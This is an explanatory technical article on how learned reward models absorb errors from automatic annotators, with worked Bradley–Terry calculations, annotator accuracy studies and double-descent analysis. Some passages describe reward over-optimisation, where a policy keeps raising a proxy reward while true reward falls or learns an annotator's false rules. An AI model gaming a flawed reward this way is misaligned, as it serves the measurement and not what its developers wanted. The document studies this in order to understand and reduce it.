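# Overfitting to annotator errors in learned reward models

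## What a learned reward is and what its variance can mean

A reward model is a neural network that gives a numerical score to an output, such as a language model's summary or a camera image of a robot at work. Developers train one when they cannot write down a formula for a good output but want a system to improve by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the system, called the policy, tries outputs and shifts towards those that score well. The reward model learns to score from labels, which are mostly judgements about which of two outputs is better. In the early work, people made these judgements. Today they often come from an automatic annotator, which can be a language model, a vision-language model (which takes images as well as text) or a program. Automatic annotators make mistakes. Overfitting to annotator errors means, loosely, that the reward model learns those mistakes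 and the policy then trains towards them.

Developers have moved away from human labels largely because of price. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, estimates that a human preference label costs about a dollar or more, at 2026 prices, and a label from a strong language model less than a cent. Developers can therefore buy many more labels, which usually helps, but the gains can stop. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), five labels per batch gave the worst results on simulated robot tasks, while ten, twenty and forty gave similar results. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (2024) reports comparable performance after doubling the rate of language-model labels. In *Reinforcement Learning From Imperfect Corrective Actions And Proxy Rewards* (2024), more imperfect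 labels tended to worsen performance under one labelling set-up, but under another they tended to make it less variable without necessarily worsening it.

### From a label to a policy

Suppose a language model writes two summaries, A and B, of the same forum post. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) label such a pair by giving a second language model the post, both summaries and some instructions, and asking which summary is better. They record the probabilities that this annotator assigns to the answers "1" and "2". Because language models tend to favour one position in the list, the researchers ask again with the order reversed and average each summary's two probabilities. If the averages are 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, those numbers form a soft label. A hard label would record only that A was preferred.

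The same design works for robots. In *RL-VLM-F*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) show a vision-language model two images and a sentence describing the goal. The model writes out a comparison, then either picks the better image or answers that there is no discernible difference. They discard the pair if the model gives the second answer. They ask for comparisons because raw scores from such models can be noisy and inconsistent.

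Comparisons have to become scores, and the standard bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each output a score r and makes the chance that A wins depend only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A gap of zero means even odds, and a gap of 2 means that A wins 88% of the time. Training adjusts the network so that these probabilities match the labels. The measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy loss, where p is the weight that the label puts on A:

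loss = −p · log σ(r(A) − r(B)) − (1 − p) · log σ(r(B) − r(A))

For the soft label of 0.6, the loss is lowest at a gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A hard label sets p to 1, so the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, from 0.69 at a gap of zero to 0.13 at 2 and 0.02 at 4. Only the other pairs in the data, early stopping or explicit regularization keep the gap from growing indefinitely.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that each score is based on very few comparisons. Statisticians developed the Bradley–Terry model for players who meet many opponents, and estimating N separate scores takes on the order of N log N random comparisons. In reward modelling each output usually enters a single comparison, so N outputs give only N/2 comparisons. The method can still work because the network computes each score from features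 of the text instead of estimating it separately. What the network learns from one pair, right or wrong, therefore also affects the scores of other outputs with similar features.

Sun and colleagues also state the assumptions behind the formula. Each output has a fixed value, which the annotator perceives with some error. The difference between the errors on two outputs follows a logistic distribution, independently for each comparison. Mistakes should then be common when the outputs are close in value and rare when they are far apart. Sun and colleagues attribute the randomness to drawing a different person from a population each time, which doesn't happen with a single automatic annotator. The formula also doesn't account for systematic errors, such as overrating every long summary, which recur each time the annotator is asked, whereas a random error might not.

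Once the reward model is ready, the policy trains on its scores. The score is now a proxy reward, standing in for the true reward, which is whatever the designer wants maximised. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write the usual objective for language models as

average proxy reward − λ · KL(trained policy ‖ starting policy)

KL divergence measures how far the trained policy's distribution of outputs has moved from the starting policy's. It is the average, over outputs sampled from the trained policy, of their log probability under the trained policy minus their log probability under the starting policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The coefficient λ sets how heavily training penalizes this divergence.

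The forum post example shows how this affects a label. Suppose the starting policy writes A and B equally often, and the reward model has learned the gap of 0.41. The policy that maximises the objective multiplies each output's starting probability by e^(r/λ) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. At λ = 1 it writes A 60% of the time, which matches the annotator's preference. At λ = 0.2 it writes A 88% of the time, and its KL divergence from the starting policy is 0.33 nats. If A is the better summary, the developer wanted this sharper policy. If B is better, the annotator's mild mistake has become the policy's usual answer without any further labelling errors.

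Developers can also use the scores without training the policy further. In best-of-N sampling, they draw N outputs for a prompt and keep the one with the highest proxy reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the KL divergence of the selected outputs' distribution from the starting policy as log N − (N − 1)/N, or 1.8 nats for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000.

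With Wang and colleagues' robots, by contrast, the reward model and the policy learn in turns, and each new batch of labels covers images that the policy recently produced. A larger label budget can therefore mean more labels per turn or more turns, and labels added late in training describe different behaviour from the early ones.

### New comparisons or repeat labels

A label budget is the number of labels used to train the reward model, and it can go toward labeling new comparisons or relabeling the same ones. *Clean or Annotate* (2021) describes this choice for ordinary classification, between labeling 12,000 examples once each and labeling 4,000 examples three times each and taking a majority vote. New comparisons show the reward model more kinds of output, while repeat labels make each comparison more reliable if their errors are independent. If an annotator is right 80% of the time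 and each answer is a fresh draw, a majority vote of three is right about 90% of the time. If the annotator always gives the same answer to the same question, the vote is still right 80% of the time but uses three times as many labels.

*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) uses theory and tests to support having crowd workers label many examples once each, as long as examples are cheap and the workers' quality is above a threshold. That advice probably applies even more strongly to automatic annotators. In *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026), strong language models varied little under a fixed prompt, and adding randomness to their answers did not reliably produce independent errors. Those models were estimating the views of groups of people rather than comparing outputs, so the result carries over only by analogy. If a study reports "more labels" without saying whether they were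 repeat labels or labels on new examples, readers can't tell whether the annotator's random errors could cancel.

### Three quantities that go by the name of variance

Reports that the learned reward "becomes more variable" as labels accumulate can refer to quite different measurements.

Reward spread is the variance of the proxy reward over the outputs that one policy produces for one prompt, under one reward model. Razin and colleagues, who call it reward variance, show that it equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two independent outputs, so it measures how far apart the reward model scores the outputs the policy is likely to produce. They warn against confusing it with the variance of gradient estimates, a more familiar quantity in reinforcement learning. Doubling every score quadruples the reward spread, so a rise in its raw value may reflect only a change of scale.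 Razin and colleagues normalise their reward models for this reason.

Estimation variance is how much the score of a single output changes when the reward model is retrained on a fresh sample of labels or from another random seed. Raw scores from different models are not directly comparable, because the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the gaps between scores. Two reward models can agree on every comparison even if one scores every output five points higher. According to *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), this shift can even differ from prompt to prompt, so scores need to be centred within each prompt before they are compared across models.

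Return variance is how much the policy's final performance differs between repeated training runs. Some of it comes from the labels, and some comes from randomness in policy training itself, which would remain even if every run used the same reward model.

The three can diverge, as a hypothetical example shows. The starting policy writes summaries X, Y and Z equally often. X has a true reward of 1, and Y and Z have a true reward of 0. The annotator cannot tell X from Y but rates Z far below both. A developer runs the whole pipeline twice with a small budget and twice with a large one, collecting fresh labels each time. In each run, the developer trains the policy until it writes only the summary with the highest score.

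| | Small budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of X, Y, Z in run 1 | 1.0, 0, −1.0 | 1.1, 0.9, −2.0 |
| Scores of X, Y, Z in run 2 | 0.4, 0, −0.4 | 0.9, 1.1, −2.0 |
| Reward spread, mean of the two runs | 0.39 | 2.01 |
| Estimation variance, mean of the three summaries | 0.06 | 0.007 |
| True reward of the final policy, runs 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Return variance | 0 | 0.25 |

With the small budget, both reward models happen to rank X highest. With the large budget, they have learned the annotator's judgments well, including the inability to tell X from Y, so a tiny disagreement between the models decides which summary the policy writes. Reward spread and return variance therefore rise with the budget in this example, but estimation variance does not. Other numbers would give other combinations. If the annotator had been able to tell X from Y, the models trained with the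 large budget would have separated the two clearly, and return variance would have stayed at zero.

The case also shows why low estimation variance is weak evidence of a good reward. Reward models trained on fresh labels from the same annotator can agree closely because they share its mistakes.

### Two things that "overfitting" can mean

In the statistical sense, a model overfits when it memorises accidents of its training sample. If an annotator errs at random on 20% of pairs, a reward model that ranks every pair correctly will agree with about 80% of the annotator's labels, whether they are training labels or fresh ones. A model that has memorised the sample agrees with 100% of the training labels, but it might rank only 85% of new pairs correctly, and it would then agree with only 71% of the annotator's fresh labels. The drop from 100% to 71% shows that the model has memorised the sample,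 and a developer can measure it without knowing the true reward.

Now suppose an annotator also errs on 20% of pairs, but only on those where the shorter summary is better. A reward model that learns this annotator perfectly matches 100% of both the training labels and fresh labels, but is right about only 80% of pairs. By the textbook definition it has not overfitted, because it has generalised to the annotator's fresh labels, including the wrong ones. More labels would shrink the gap in the first case, but here they would only reinforce the annotator's rule. Detecting the error requires a check independent of the annotator, such as careful human judgement or a program that can verify the answer.

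People call both of these overfitting to annotator errors, and there is some reason to expect that copying a wrong rule faithfully matters more when the annotator is a model. Lee and colleagues describe training a reward model on a model's labels as a form of distillation, which means copying one model's behaviour into another. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy with little bias, whereas synthetic data is "low-noise and high-bias". He doesn't present this as a measurement, and a small or badly prompted annotator model can easily be noisy too.

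Unlike overfitting in the reward model, over-optimisation happens in the policy. The proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward rises at first and then falls. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting because the policy does get better at the proxy, on new prompts as well as old ones, and the fault lies in what the proxy measures. Either kind of overfitting in the reward model can contribute to over-optimisation, since a search for high scores also finds outputs whose scores are too high. But over-optimisation can also occur without wrong labels. Gao and colleagues use a fixed "gold" reward model in place of the true reward, and always label the output with the higher gold score as preferred. No label is wrong by that standard, yet the policies still over-optimise, because a smaller reward model fitted to a finite number of comparisons only approximates the gold model.

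## Which annotator errors fade as labels are added and which do not

Random errors tend to cancel as labels accumulate, while systematic errors do not. The benefit of collecting more labels therefore depends on the pattern of an annotator's mistakes as well as their number.

### Random flips

In the simplest case, a flip reverses the annotator's answer with probability e, whatever the pair. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, give a general rule in which the probability of a flip can vary from pair to pair, and a constant e is its special case. Let p be the probability that an annotator without flips prefers output A to output B. The labels then favour A with probability

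q = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

Subtracting one half from each side gives q − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½). If e is below one half, q is on the same side of one half as p, so the better output still gets most of the labels. At e = ½ each output is equally likely to get the label, and above that the worse output gets most of them.

Flips do make each label less informative. With n labels on a close pair, the observed share of wins for A typically differs from q by about 1/(2√n). Flips shrink the distance between q and one half by the factor 1 − 2e, so n has to grow by about 1/(1 − 2e)² to compensate. That is 1.6 times as many labels at e = 0.1, 4 times as many at 0.25 and 25 times as many at 0.4. For a pair with p = 0.6, a 95% chance that the majority favours A takes about 65 labels without flips and about 270 at e = 0.25. Developers rarely collect that many labels on one pair, because the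 reward model pools evidence from pairs with similar features, but the number of pooled labels has to grow by roughly the same factor.

Random flips also shrink the gaps between reward scores. The Bradley–Terry gap that matches a preference probability of q is log(q/(1 − q)). With a flip rate of e, q can't exceed 1 − e, so the gap can't exceed log((1 − e)/e), which is 2.20 at e = 0.1 and 1.10 at e = 0.25. At e = 0.25, a true gap of 2 shrinks to 0.80 and a true gap of 4 to 1.05. Flips multiply small gaps by about 1 − 2e. This shrinkage occurs even with unlimited labels, but when labels are few, a network that memorises the flipped ones can still learn gaps far above the limit.

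Because large gaps shrink more than small ones, no set of scores fits the flipped labels exactly. Suppose A is 2 points better than B, and B is 2 points better than C. At e = 0.25, the labels imply gaps of 0.80 between A and B, 0.80 between B and C, and 1.05 between A and C. Scores have to add up, so the first two gaps would require the gap between A and C to be 1.60, and the fitted scores are a compromise. If the developer compares every pair equally often, the fitted scores rank the outputs by their share of wins, and the order is correct given enough labels, but this isn't guaranteed if some pairs are compared more often than others.

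### Errors that the annotator repeats

A second calculation adds errors that stay the same however often the developer asks for a label. To keep the algebra short, the labels are ratings of single outputs instead of comparisons. Suppose that true reward has variance 1 across a policy's outputs. The annotator's long-run rating of an output, the average over endless repeats, equals the true reward plus a fixed error with variance b² = 0.5 across outputs. Each label is the long-run rating plus fresh noise with variance 4. The true reward, fixed error and noise are independent and normally distributed with mean zero.

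The developer collects n labels for each output and averages them. An average of a few noisy labels exaggerates the differences between outputs, so the developer shrinks it towards the overall mean, much as regularization does in a real reward model. With v = 1 + b² = 1.5, the best estimate of the long-run rating multiplies the average by v/(v + 4/n). The resulting scores have these properties:

reward spread = v² / (v + 4/n)

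correlation with true reward = 1 / √(v + 4/n)

correlation with the long-run rating = √(v / (v + 4/n))

estimation variance = (4/n) · v² / (v + 4/n)²

| Labels per output | Reward spread | Estimation variance | Correlation with the annotator's long-run rating | Correlation with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 1.29 | 0.18 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
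| 64 | 1.44 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Unlimited | 1.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.82 |

Reward spread more than triples between 1 label per output and 64, while the scores become much more accurate. The developer has little reason to score any output far from the mean with only one label, but more labels make the differences between outputs reliable enough to keep. A rise in reward spread can therefore be a sign that the model is learning. Estimation variance also rises at first, from 0.30 with one label to 0.36 with four, because weaker shrinkage adds more noise than the three extra labels remove. A developer who made that change would find the scores more spread out and the retrained models further apart, even though the correlation with true reward had risen from 0.43 to 0.63.

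The annotator's fixed error limits the correlation with true reward to 0.82, which is 1/√1.5. Going from 16 labels per output to 64 raises that correlation by only 0.04, while the correlation with the annotator's long-run rating approaches 1. Even with unlimited labels, fixed errors make up a third of the reward variance. An annotator with equally noisy labels but no fixed error would reach 0.82 with eight labels per output.

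In the table, fresh noise in ratings averages out completely as labels are added, so the spread approaches 1.5, the full variance of the long-run ratings. In the flip calculation, noise in comparisons also determines how large the fitted gaps are, so some compression remains however many labels the developer collects.

The calculation also scores each output separately, so extra labels in the table are repeat labels. When the reward model is a neural network, new comparisons can remove some fixed errors that repeat labels leave in place. These errors tend to cancel across outputs if they are unrelated to any feature the network can pick up, but not if they correlate with a feature such as length.

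The flip formula also covers this case if the error rate e can differ between kinds of pair. With more labels, the model learns the right order for kinds of pair where e is below one half and the reverse order where e is above it. An annotator that errs on 20% of every kind of pair therefore does no lasting harm to the ranking, while one that errs on 90% of one recognisable kind and 2% of the rest can teach the model a false rule, even with a lower overall error rate.

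### How often automatic annotators are wrong

Lee and colleagues provided early evidence on language models by comparing labels from Google's PaLM 2 models with human judgements of summaries. The largest model agreed with people on 78.0% of pairs, a smaller one on 73.8% and the smallest on 62.7%. On the same dataset, people agreed with one another 73–77% of the time.

Human labels also contain mistakes, so agreement with them doesn't directly measure accuracy. If every pair has one right answer and people err independently, two people who are each wrong 15% of the time agree on about 75% of pairs. A model that agrees with such a person on 78% of pairs would be wrong on only about 10%. But Lee and colleagues kept only the summary pairs that the human annotator had labeled with high confidence, and human labels are probably more reliable there. If all of those labels were right, the model would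 be wrong on 22%. For the same reason, the comparison with the 73–77% figure probably makes the model look better than it is. If the model and the people share a bias, such as a preference for long summaries, the true error rate could be even higher than 22%.

Smaller models were also more likely to favour a summary because of its position in the prompt, which Lee and colleagues suggest is one cause of these models' lower agreement. If the developer shuffles the order at random, these mistakes are unrelated to the summaries' content, so they behave like random flips across many new comparisons. Repeating the same question in the same order would not remove them.

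Lee and colleagues also tried a form of repeat labelling. They sampled several written rationales for each pair and averaged the resulting preferences, but agreement with people fell. Averaging should have raised it if the annotator was usually right and its mistakes were independent. Part of the drop may have come from the sampling, since randomly sampled rationales can be worse than the most likely one. Still, the result gives little reason to expect that asking the same model again will correct its mistakes.

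The wording of the prompt also mattered. Adding eight worked examples to a detailed prompt cut agreement on summaries from 77.4% to 69.8%. A developer who labeled a whole dataset with that prompt would introduce the extra mistakes into every batch.

*VLM-AR3L* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as image annotators on ten simulated tasks, including opening a drawer and milking a cow in the video game Minecraft. Each test used 100 pairs of images, and the second image was closer to the goal in half of them. Gemini 2.0 Flash was right on 70–91% of pairs, depending on the task, and GPT-4.1 nano on 60–81%. Several small open models stayed near 50% on most tasks. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their results are weak evidence of how accurate the best models of late 2026 are.

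A model can score 50% on this test either by answering at random or by never choosing the second image, because the researchers counted "unsure" together with "the first image is better". One of the small models, DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny, scored exactly 50% on five of the ten tasks. Random answers only dilute the data, but a constant answer could bias the learned rewards if the order of the images followed a pattern, such as the later frame always coming second.

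Scores far below 50% are worse than either. CLIP, a 2021 model that measures how well an image matches a caption, was right on only 7% of the pairs for opening a drawer. Chance can't explain this result, because with 100 pairs it moves a score of 50% by only about 5 percentage points. In the flip formula, CLIP's error rate is e = 0.93, so its labels carry as much information as those of an annotator with a 7% error rate, but with the preferences reversed. Additional labels would increase a reward model's confidence in the reversed ranking.

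Chen and colleagues also varied the prompt. Phi-3.5, a small Microsoft model, was right on 90% of the cow-milking pairs when they asked it a yes-or-no question, whether the second image was more likely to achieve the goal. Its accuracy fell to 58% when they asked it to choose between the first image, the second image and no difference. Gemini's score of 70% on moving a glass of water came from a longer prompt with intermediate questions. It scored 58% with the single question the researchers later used in training. Accuracy measured for one combination of model, prompt and task may therefore not carry over to another.

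### Where the mistakes fall

Automatic annotators make many of their mistakes on pairs that are hard to tell apart. Wang and colleagues sorted pairs of images into ten groups by how much the two images differed in true task progress. As the difference grew, the annotator's error rate generally fell, and so did the share of pairs it marked as having no discernible difference. The trend was clearest for balancing a pole, opening a drawer and pushing a ball into a goal.

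*Curriculum-RLAIF* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trend for text. It uses a dataset of summaries in which human annotators rated their confidence from 1 to 9. Labels from Meta's language model LLaMA-3.3-70B matched the human labels less often where the annotators' confidence was low. The human labels are probably less reliable on those pairs too, so model errors may not explain all of the decline.

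Mistakes on pairs close in value are the kind the Bradley–Terry formula allows for. They also do little harm, because a policy that prefers the slightly worse of two similar outputs loses little true reward. But outputs that look alike to an annotator can differ greatly in value. Li and colleagues describe a simulated football task in which the goal sometimes hides most of the ball, so a vision-language model may overlook it.

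Li and colleagues measured error rates for three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model from Alibaba. On the pole-balancing task, the models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters gave wrong labels for 45.8%, 7.0% and 0.8% of pairs. On the football task, the rates were 46.3%, 35.6% and 29.6%. In both tasks, the mistakes were often on similar images.

This pattern may explain why the smallest model was more useful than expected from its error rate. A policy trained with its pole-balancing labels reached a return of −201, where values closer to zero are better. With random flips at the same 45.8% rate, the return was −2,237. If 90% of the pairs were so similar that the annotator guessed, and it erred on 8% of the rest, the overall error rate would also be 45.8%. If (1 − 2e)² roughly measures the information in a label with error rate e, the clear tenth of the pairs would contain about ten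 times as much information as the whole dataset under uniform flips.

By contrast, the larger vision-language models' errors did more harm than random ones. At an error rate of 7.0%, labels from the 32-billion-parameter model led to a return of −158, compared with −22 for randomly flipped labels. Li and colleagues ran the larger models with only one random seed, so this reversal may be due to chance. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a vision-language model's errors are always less harmful than random ones.

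Feature-dependent noise consists of mistakes whose probability depends on what is being compared. To study it in a controlled setting, Li and colleagues replaced the vision-language model with a program that had access to the true returns of simulated robots. The program labelled pairs of movement sequences correctly, and the researchers then reversed 10% to 40% of the labels according to different rules. One rule reversed labels on the most similar pairs. Another reversed them on pairs in which the robots used joint forces of very different size. A third reversed them on the most uncertain pairs, meaning those for which the current reward model predicted the closest returns.

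The damage done by a given share of wrong labels depended on which labels were wrong. With 30% of labels reversed, a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah reached an average return of 473 when the flips were uniform, 381 when they fell on similar sequences and 182 when they fell on pairs that the reward model was unsure about. For a walking robot with 40% reversed, errors on similar sequences did less harm than uniform flips, with an average return of 360 compared with 120. Each figure averages five runs, with standard deviations from 83 to 166, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

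These results also depend on the training method. The experiments used RIME, which removes or reverses labels that conflict with the reward model's predictions. It works best when wrong labels contradict what the model has already learned, but a wrong label on a pair with nearly equal predicted returns contradicts very little and can go undetected. Li and colleagues found that RIME often did no better on feature-dependent noise than methods with no filter. Part of the damage therefore comes from using a filter designed for uniform flips.

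The third rule also shows that an error pattern can change during training. It reverses labels on pairs the reward model is uncertain about, and that uncertainty depends on the labels the model has already received. These are also the pairs where correct labels would help the model most. The simulation assumes that real annotators find the same pairs difficult, and the evidence on close pairs makes some overlap plausible.

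### Labels computed from sampled solutions

Programs that check answers can also produce systematic errors. In mathematics, developers often want to reward each step of a solution, which requires a label for every step. Human labels are expensive, so a common substitute is to have a language model write several continuations from a given step and count how many reach the known final answer. A soft label is the share that do, while a hard label marks the step as correct if at least one does.

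Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* that such labels depend on the model that writes the continuations. A capable model may correct a wrong step and still reach the right answer, so the wrong step gets a good label. A correct step may get a bad label if a weaker model continues from it and makes a mistake later.

Sampling more continuations removes random sampling error but not this dependence. Suppose a model recovers from a certain wrong step 10% of the time. The soft label settles at 0.1 as the number of continuations grows, and the label for a correct step early in a hard problem can settle at the same value. With hard labels, sampling more continuations makes the model's wrong steps more likely to be accepted and its correct steps less likely to be rejected. The chance of marking this wrong step as correct is 10%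 with one continuation, 57% with eight and 99.9% with 64. For a correct step with the same 10% success rate, the chance of rejection falls from 90% to 43% and then to 0.1%.

Xie and colleagues compared hard labels with human judgements of the same steps. Across seven models from the Qwen2.5 family, the labels matched the human judgements on 61.0–66.5% of steps. Larger models did not produce better labels. The general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters reached 63.1%, while a mathematics model with 1.5 billion reached 65.5%. Xie and colleagues also report that such labels deviate from human ones however many continuations are used.

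To test whether self-correction caused some of the errors, they used a second language model to find continuations that reached the right answer only by revising the step, and stopped counting these as successes. Accuracy rose by 1.4 to 10 percentage points, depending on the models. Self-correction therefore accounts for some of the errors, but even the best combination of models was right on only 71.0% of steps.

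Their case studies show such errors in the scores of a trained reward model. One solution treated 481 as a prime number, although it is 13 × 37. A reward model trained on the uncorrected labels gave that step 88.9 out of 100. It gave 40.3 to a step in another solution that correctly converted the base-3 number 212 to 23. After training on the corrected labels, the incorrect step scored 42.6 and the correct one 90.6.

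## How a reward model memorises wrong labels

Random errors cancel only if the reward model averages over them. A network with enough adjustable weights can instead fit every training label exactly, including the wrong ones, which statisticians call interpolation. The learned scores then depend on the chance errors in that particular sample of labels. Under some conditions, adding more labels first increases this dependence and then reduces it.

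### Fitting every label exactly

Linear regression is the simplest setting in which a reward model memorises wrong labels. Suppose each output has p numerical features, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, and that the true reward is a weighted sum of them. An annotator rates n outputs, and each rating equals the true reward plus random noise with variance s². The developer chooses the weights that minimise the sum of squared differences between predicted and actual ratings.

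With more ratings than features, one set of weights fits best, and it usually misses every rating by a little. With fewer ratings than features, infinitely many sets of weights match all the ratings exactly. The usual choice is the minimum-norm solution, which has the smallest sum of squared weights. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) notes that gradient descent starting from zero converges to this solution. A developer who trains a linear reward model to convergence with no penalty on the weights therefore gets this solution by default.

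One wrong label can badly distort a linear reward model, even with only two features. Let the true reward equal the first feature. Output A has features (1, 0) and output B has features (1, 0.1), so both are worth 1. The annotator correctly rates A at 1 but rates B at 1.3. With A's rating alone, the minimum-norm weights are (1, 0), which are correct. Adding B's rating makes (1, 3) the only exact fit, because the second feature differs by only 0.1 between A and B and so needs a weight of 3 to account for the 0.3 error. An output with features (0, 1), which is worth nothing, now scores 3. If the annotator then correctly rates this third output at 0, no weights can match all three ratings, and the best fit is about (1.15, 0.01), which is much closer to the true weights.

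The same thing happens with many features when n is close to p. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (Nakkiran, 2019) explains that a new output's features are mostly a combination of features the model has already seen, plus a small new component. To fit the noise in the new rating, the model has to change its weights by a large amount along that component.

Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, derive the average size of the effect. For a new output, the expected squared difference between the learned reward and the true reward includes a variance term that comes from label noise:

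variance from label noise = s²n / (p − n − 1) if n < p − 1

variance from label noise = s²p / (n − p − 1) if n > p + 1

Both expressions grow without limit as n approaches p, and the expected error is infinite when n is within 1 of p. If n is below p, there is also an error of (1 − n/p)r² that would remain even with perfect labels, because n ratings can determine only n of the p directions in which the weights can vary. The squared signal, r², is the sum of the squared true weights, and with these features it is also the variance of the true reward across outputs. The table uses p = 1,000 and r² = 1.

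| Ratings n | Variance from label noise, s² = 1 | Total error, s² = 1 | Total error, s² = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.25 | 1.05 | 0.80 |
| 500 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.51 |
| 900 | 9.1 | 9.2 | 0.19 |
| 1,100 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 0.10 |
| 2,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| 5,000 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0025 |

In the noisy case, the variance is as low with 200 ratings as with 5,000, but about 36 times higher with 900. A reward model that gave every output the same score would have a total error of 1, and the developer needs more than 2,000 noisy ratings to do better.

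With little label noise, the peak nearly vanishes. At s² = 0.01, the error falls from each row of the table to the next, although a narrow peak remains between the rows, with an error of 1.1 at 990 ratings. At s² = 0.0001, the error at 990 ratings is only 0.02. The analysis by Hastie and colleagues also implies that the error starts to rise at n = p(1 − s/r) if r is larger than s, and from the first rating otherwise. For s = 0.1 and r = 1, the rise starts at 900 ratings.

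In Belkin and colleagues' version of these formulas, the squared weights of any features the model lacks add to the noise term s². An annotator's consistent errors, and not only random slips, can therefore act as noise if they are unrelated to the features the reward model uses.

Estimation variance depends on what the developer resamples. If the developer collects new ratings of the same outputs, the retrained models differ only because of label noise. If the developer also draws new outputs, Nakkiran's decomposition adds a term of about (n/p)(1 − n/p)r² when n is below p. This term is largest at n = p/2, where it equals r²/4. So even when every label is correct, a larger budget can increase estimation variance while reducing total error.

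The spread of the learned reward also peaks. At s² = 1, its variance across new outputs is about 0.45 with 200 ratings, 10 with 900 and 1.25 with 5,000, compared with 1 for the true reward. Nearly all the spread at 900 ratings is memorised noise. In the earlier calculation with repeat labels, by contrast, the spread grew because the ratings became reliable enough to keep.

Most reward models learn from comparisons rather than ratings. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, fitting the Bradley–Terry formula amounts to logistic regression on the difference between the two outputs' features. *A Model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification* (2019) includes logistic data of this kind. With fewer comparisons than features, some set of weights ranks every training pair as the annotator did. As with a single hard label, the data then don't limit the gaps in reward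 between paired outputs, so the size of the gaps depends on when training stops.

### The same peak in neural networks

Researchers call the pattern double descent because the error falls, rises to a peak where the model can just fit all the training data, and then falls again. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces it to work about three decades older than the papers that made it well known, and notes that the same explanation applies to linear models and neural networks.

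Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found the double descent pattern in modern networks as they varied model size and the number of training epochs (passes over the data). They explain both results with effective model complexity, which is roughly the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit with almost no error. Performance is most likely to suffer when the dataset is about that size. Longer training raises the effective complexity, so a network that cannot memorise a set of labels in one pass may do so after many. The updated journal version, *Deep double descent*, identifies regimes in which even quadrupling the number of training examples hurts performance.

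Wrong labels strengthen double descent. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) reports that added label noise raises the peak in test error and shifts it towards larger models, but that some deep networks show no peak. In *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022), image classifiers trained with 20% wrong labels went through double descent over 4,000 epochs, but only if they were wide enough to fit the labels. Few developers would train a reward model for 4,000 epochs, so these experiments are better evidence that double descent can happen than that it usually does.

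### Regularization and early stopping

A penalty on large weights removes the peak in the linear model. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (*Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, 2020) study ridge regression, which adds λ times the sum of squared weights to the squared error. For independent standard normal features, the best penalty is λ = ps²/r², regardless of the number of ratings. They prove that with this penalty, or any larger one, the expected error never rises as ratings are added.

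For s² = r² = 1 and large p, the error under the best penalty is approximately (√(a² + 4) − a)/2, where a = n/p. The next table compares this error with that of the unpenalised fit, again for p = 1,000.

| Ratings n | Total error, no penalty | Total error, best penalty | Variance from label noise, best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 500 | 1.5 | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| 900 | 9.2 | 0.65 | 0.16 |
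| 1,100 | 10.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| 2,000 | 1.0 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| 5,000 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.15 |

The error now falls steadily, but the variance from label noise still quadruples between 200 and 2,000 ratings. As in the earlier calculation with repeat labels, retrained models can differ more from each other even as their scores improve, because the penalty restrains the weights less as ratings accumulate.

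A developer can set the penalty without knowing s² and r² by using cross-validation, which tests each candidate penalty on ratings held out from training. Hastie and colleagues show that the penalty chosen this way comes arbitrarily close to the best value in large samples. The held-out ratings can come from the same annotator, because the aim is only to stop the model from learning unpredictable noise. Cross-validation would not reveal a systematic error, since the held-out ratings contain it too. Early stopping has much the same effect as a penalty, because weights that start near zero have less time to grow.

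Nakkiran and colleagues also construct a case in which this guarantee fails. The features are not normally distributed, the noise is stronger for some inputs than others, and extra data hurts even with the best ridge penalty. Automatic annotators also make more mistakes on some pairs than others, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. In tests on convolutional networks, however, a well-chosen penalty still removed or reduced the peak.

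*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) questions whether double descent matters much in practice. Researchers no longer expect to see it when models are trained with early stopping and stochastic gradient descent, which may be why it is generally absent from studies of how language models improve with size and data. OpenAI's *Deep double descent* likewise says the peak appears in models trained without early stopping or regularization.

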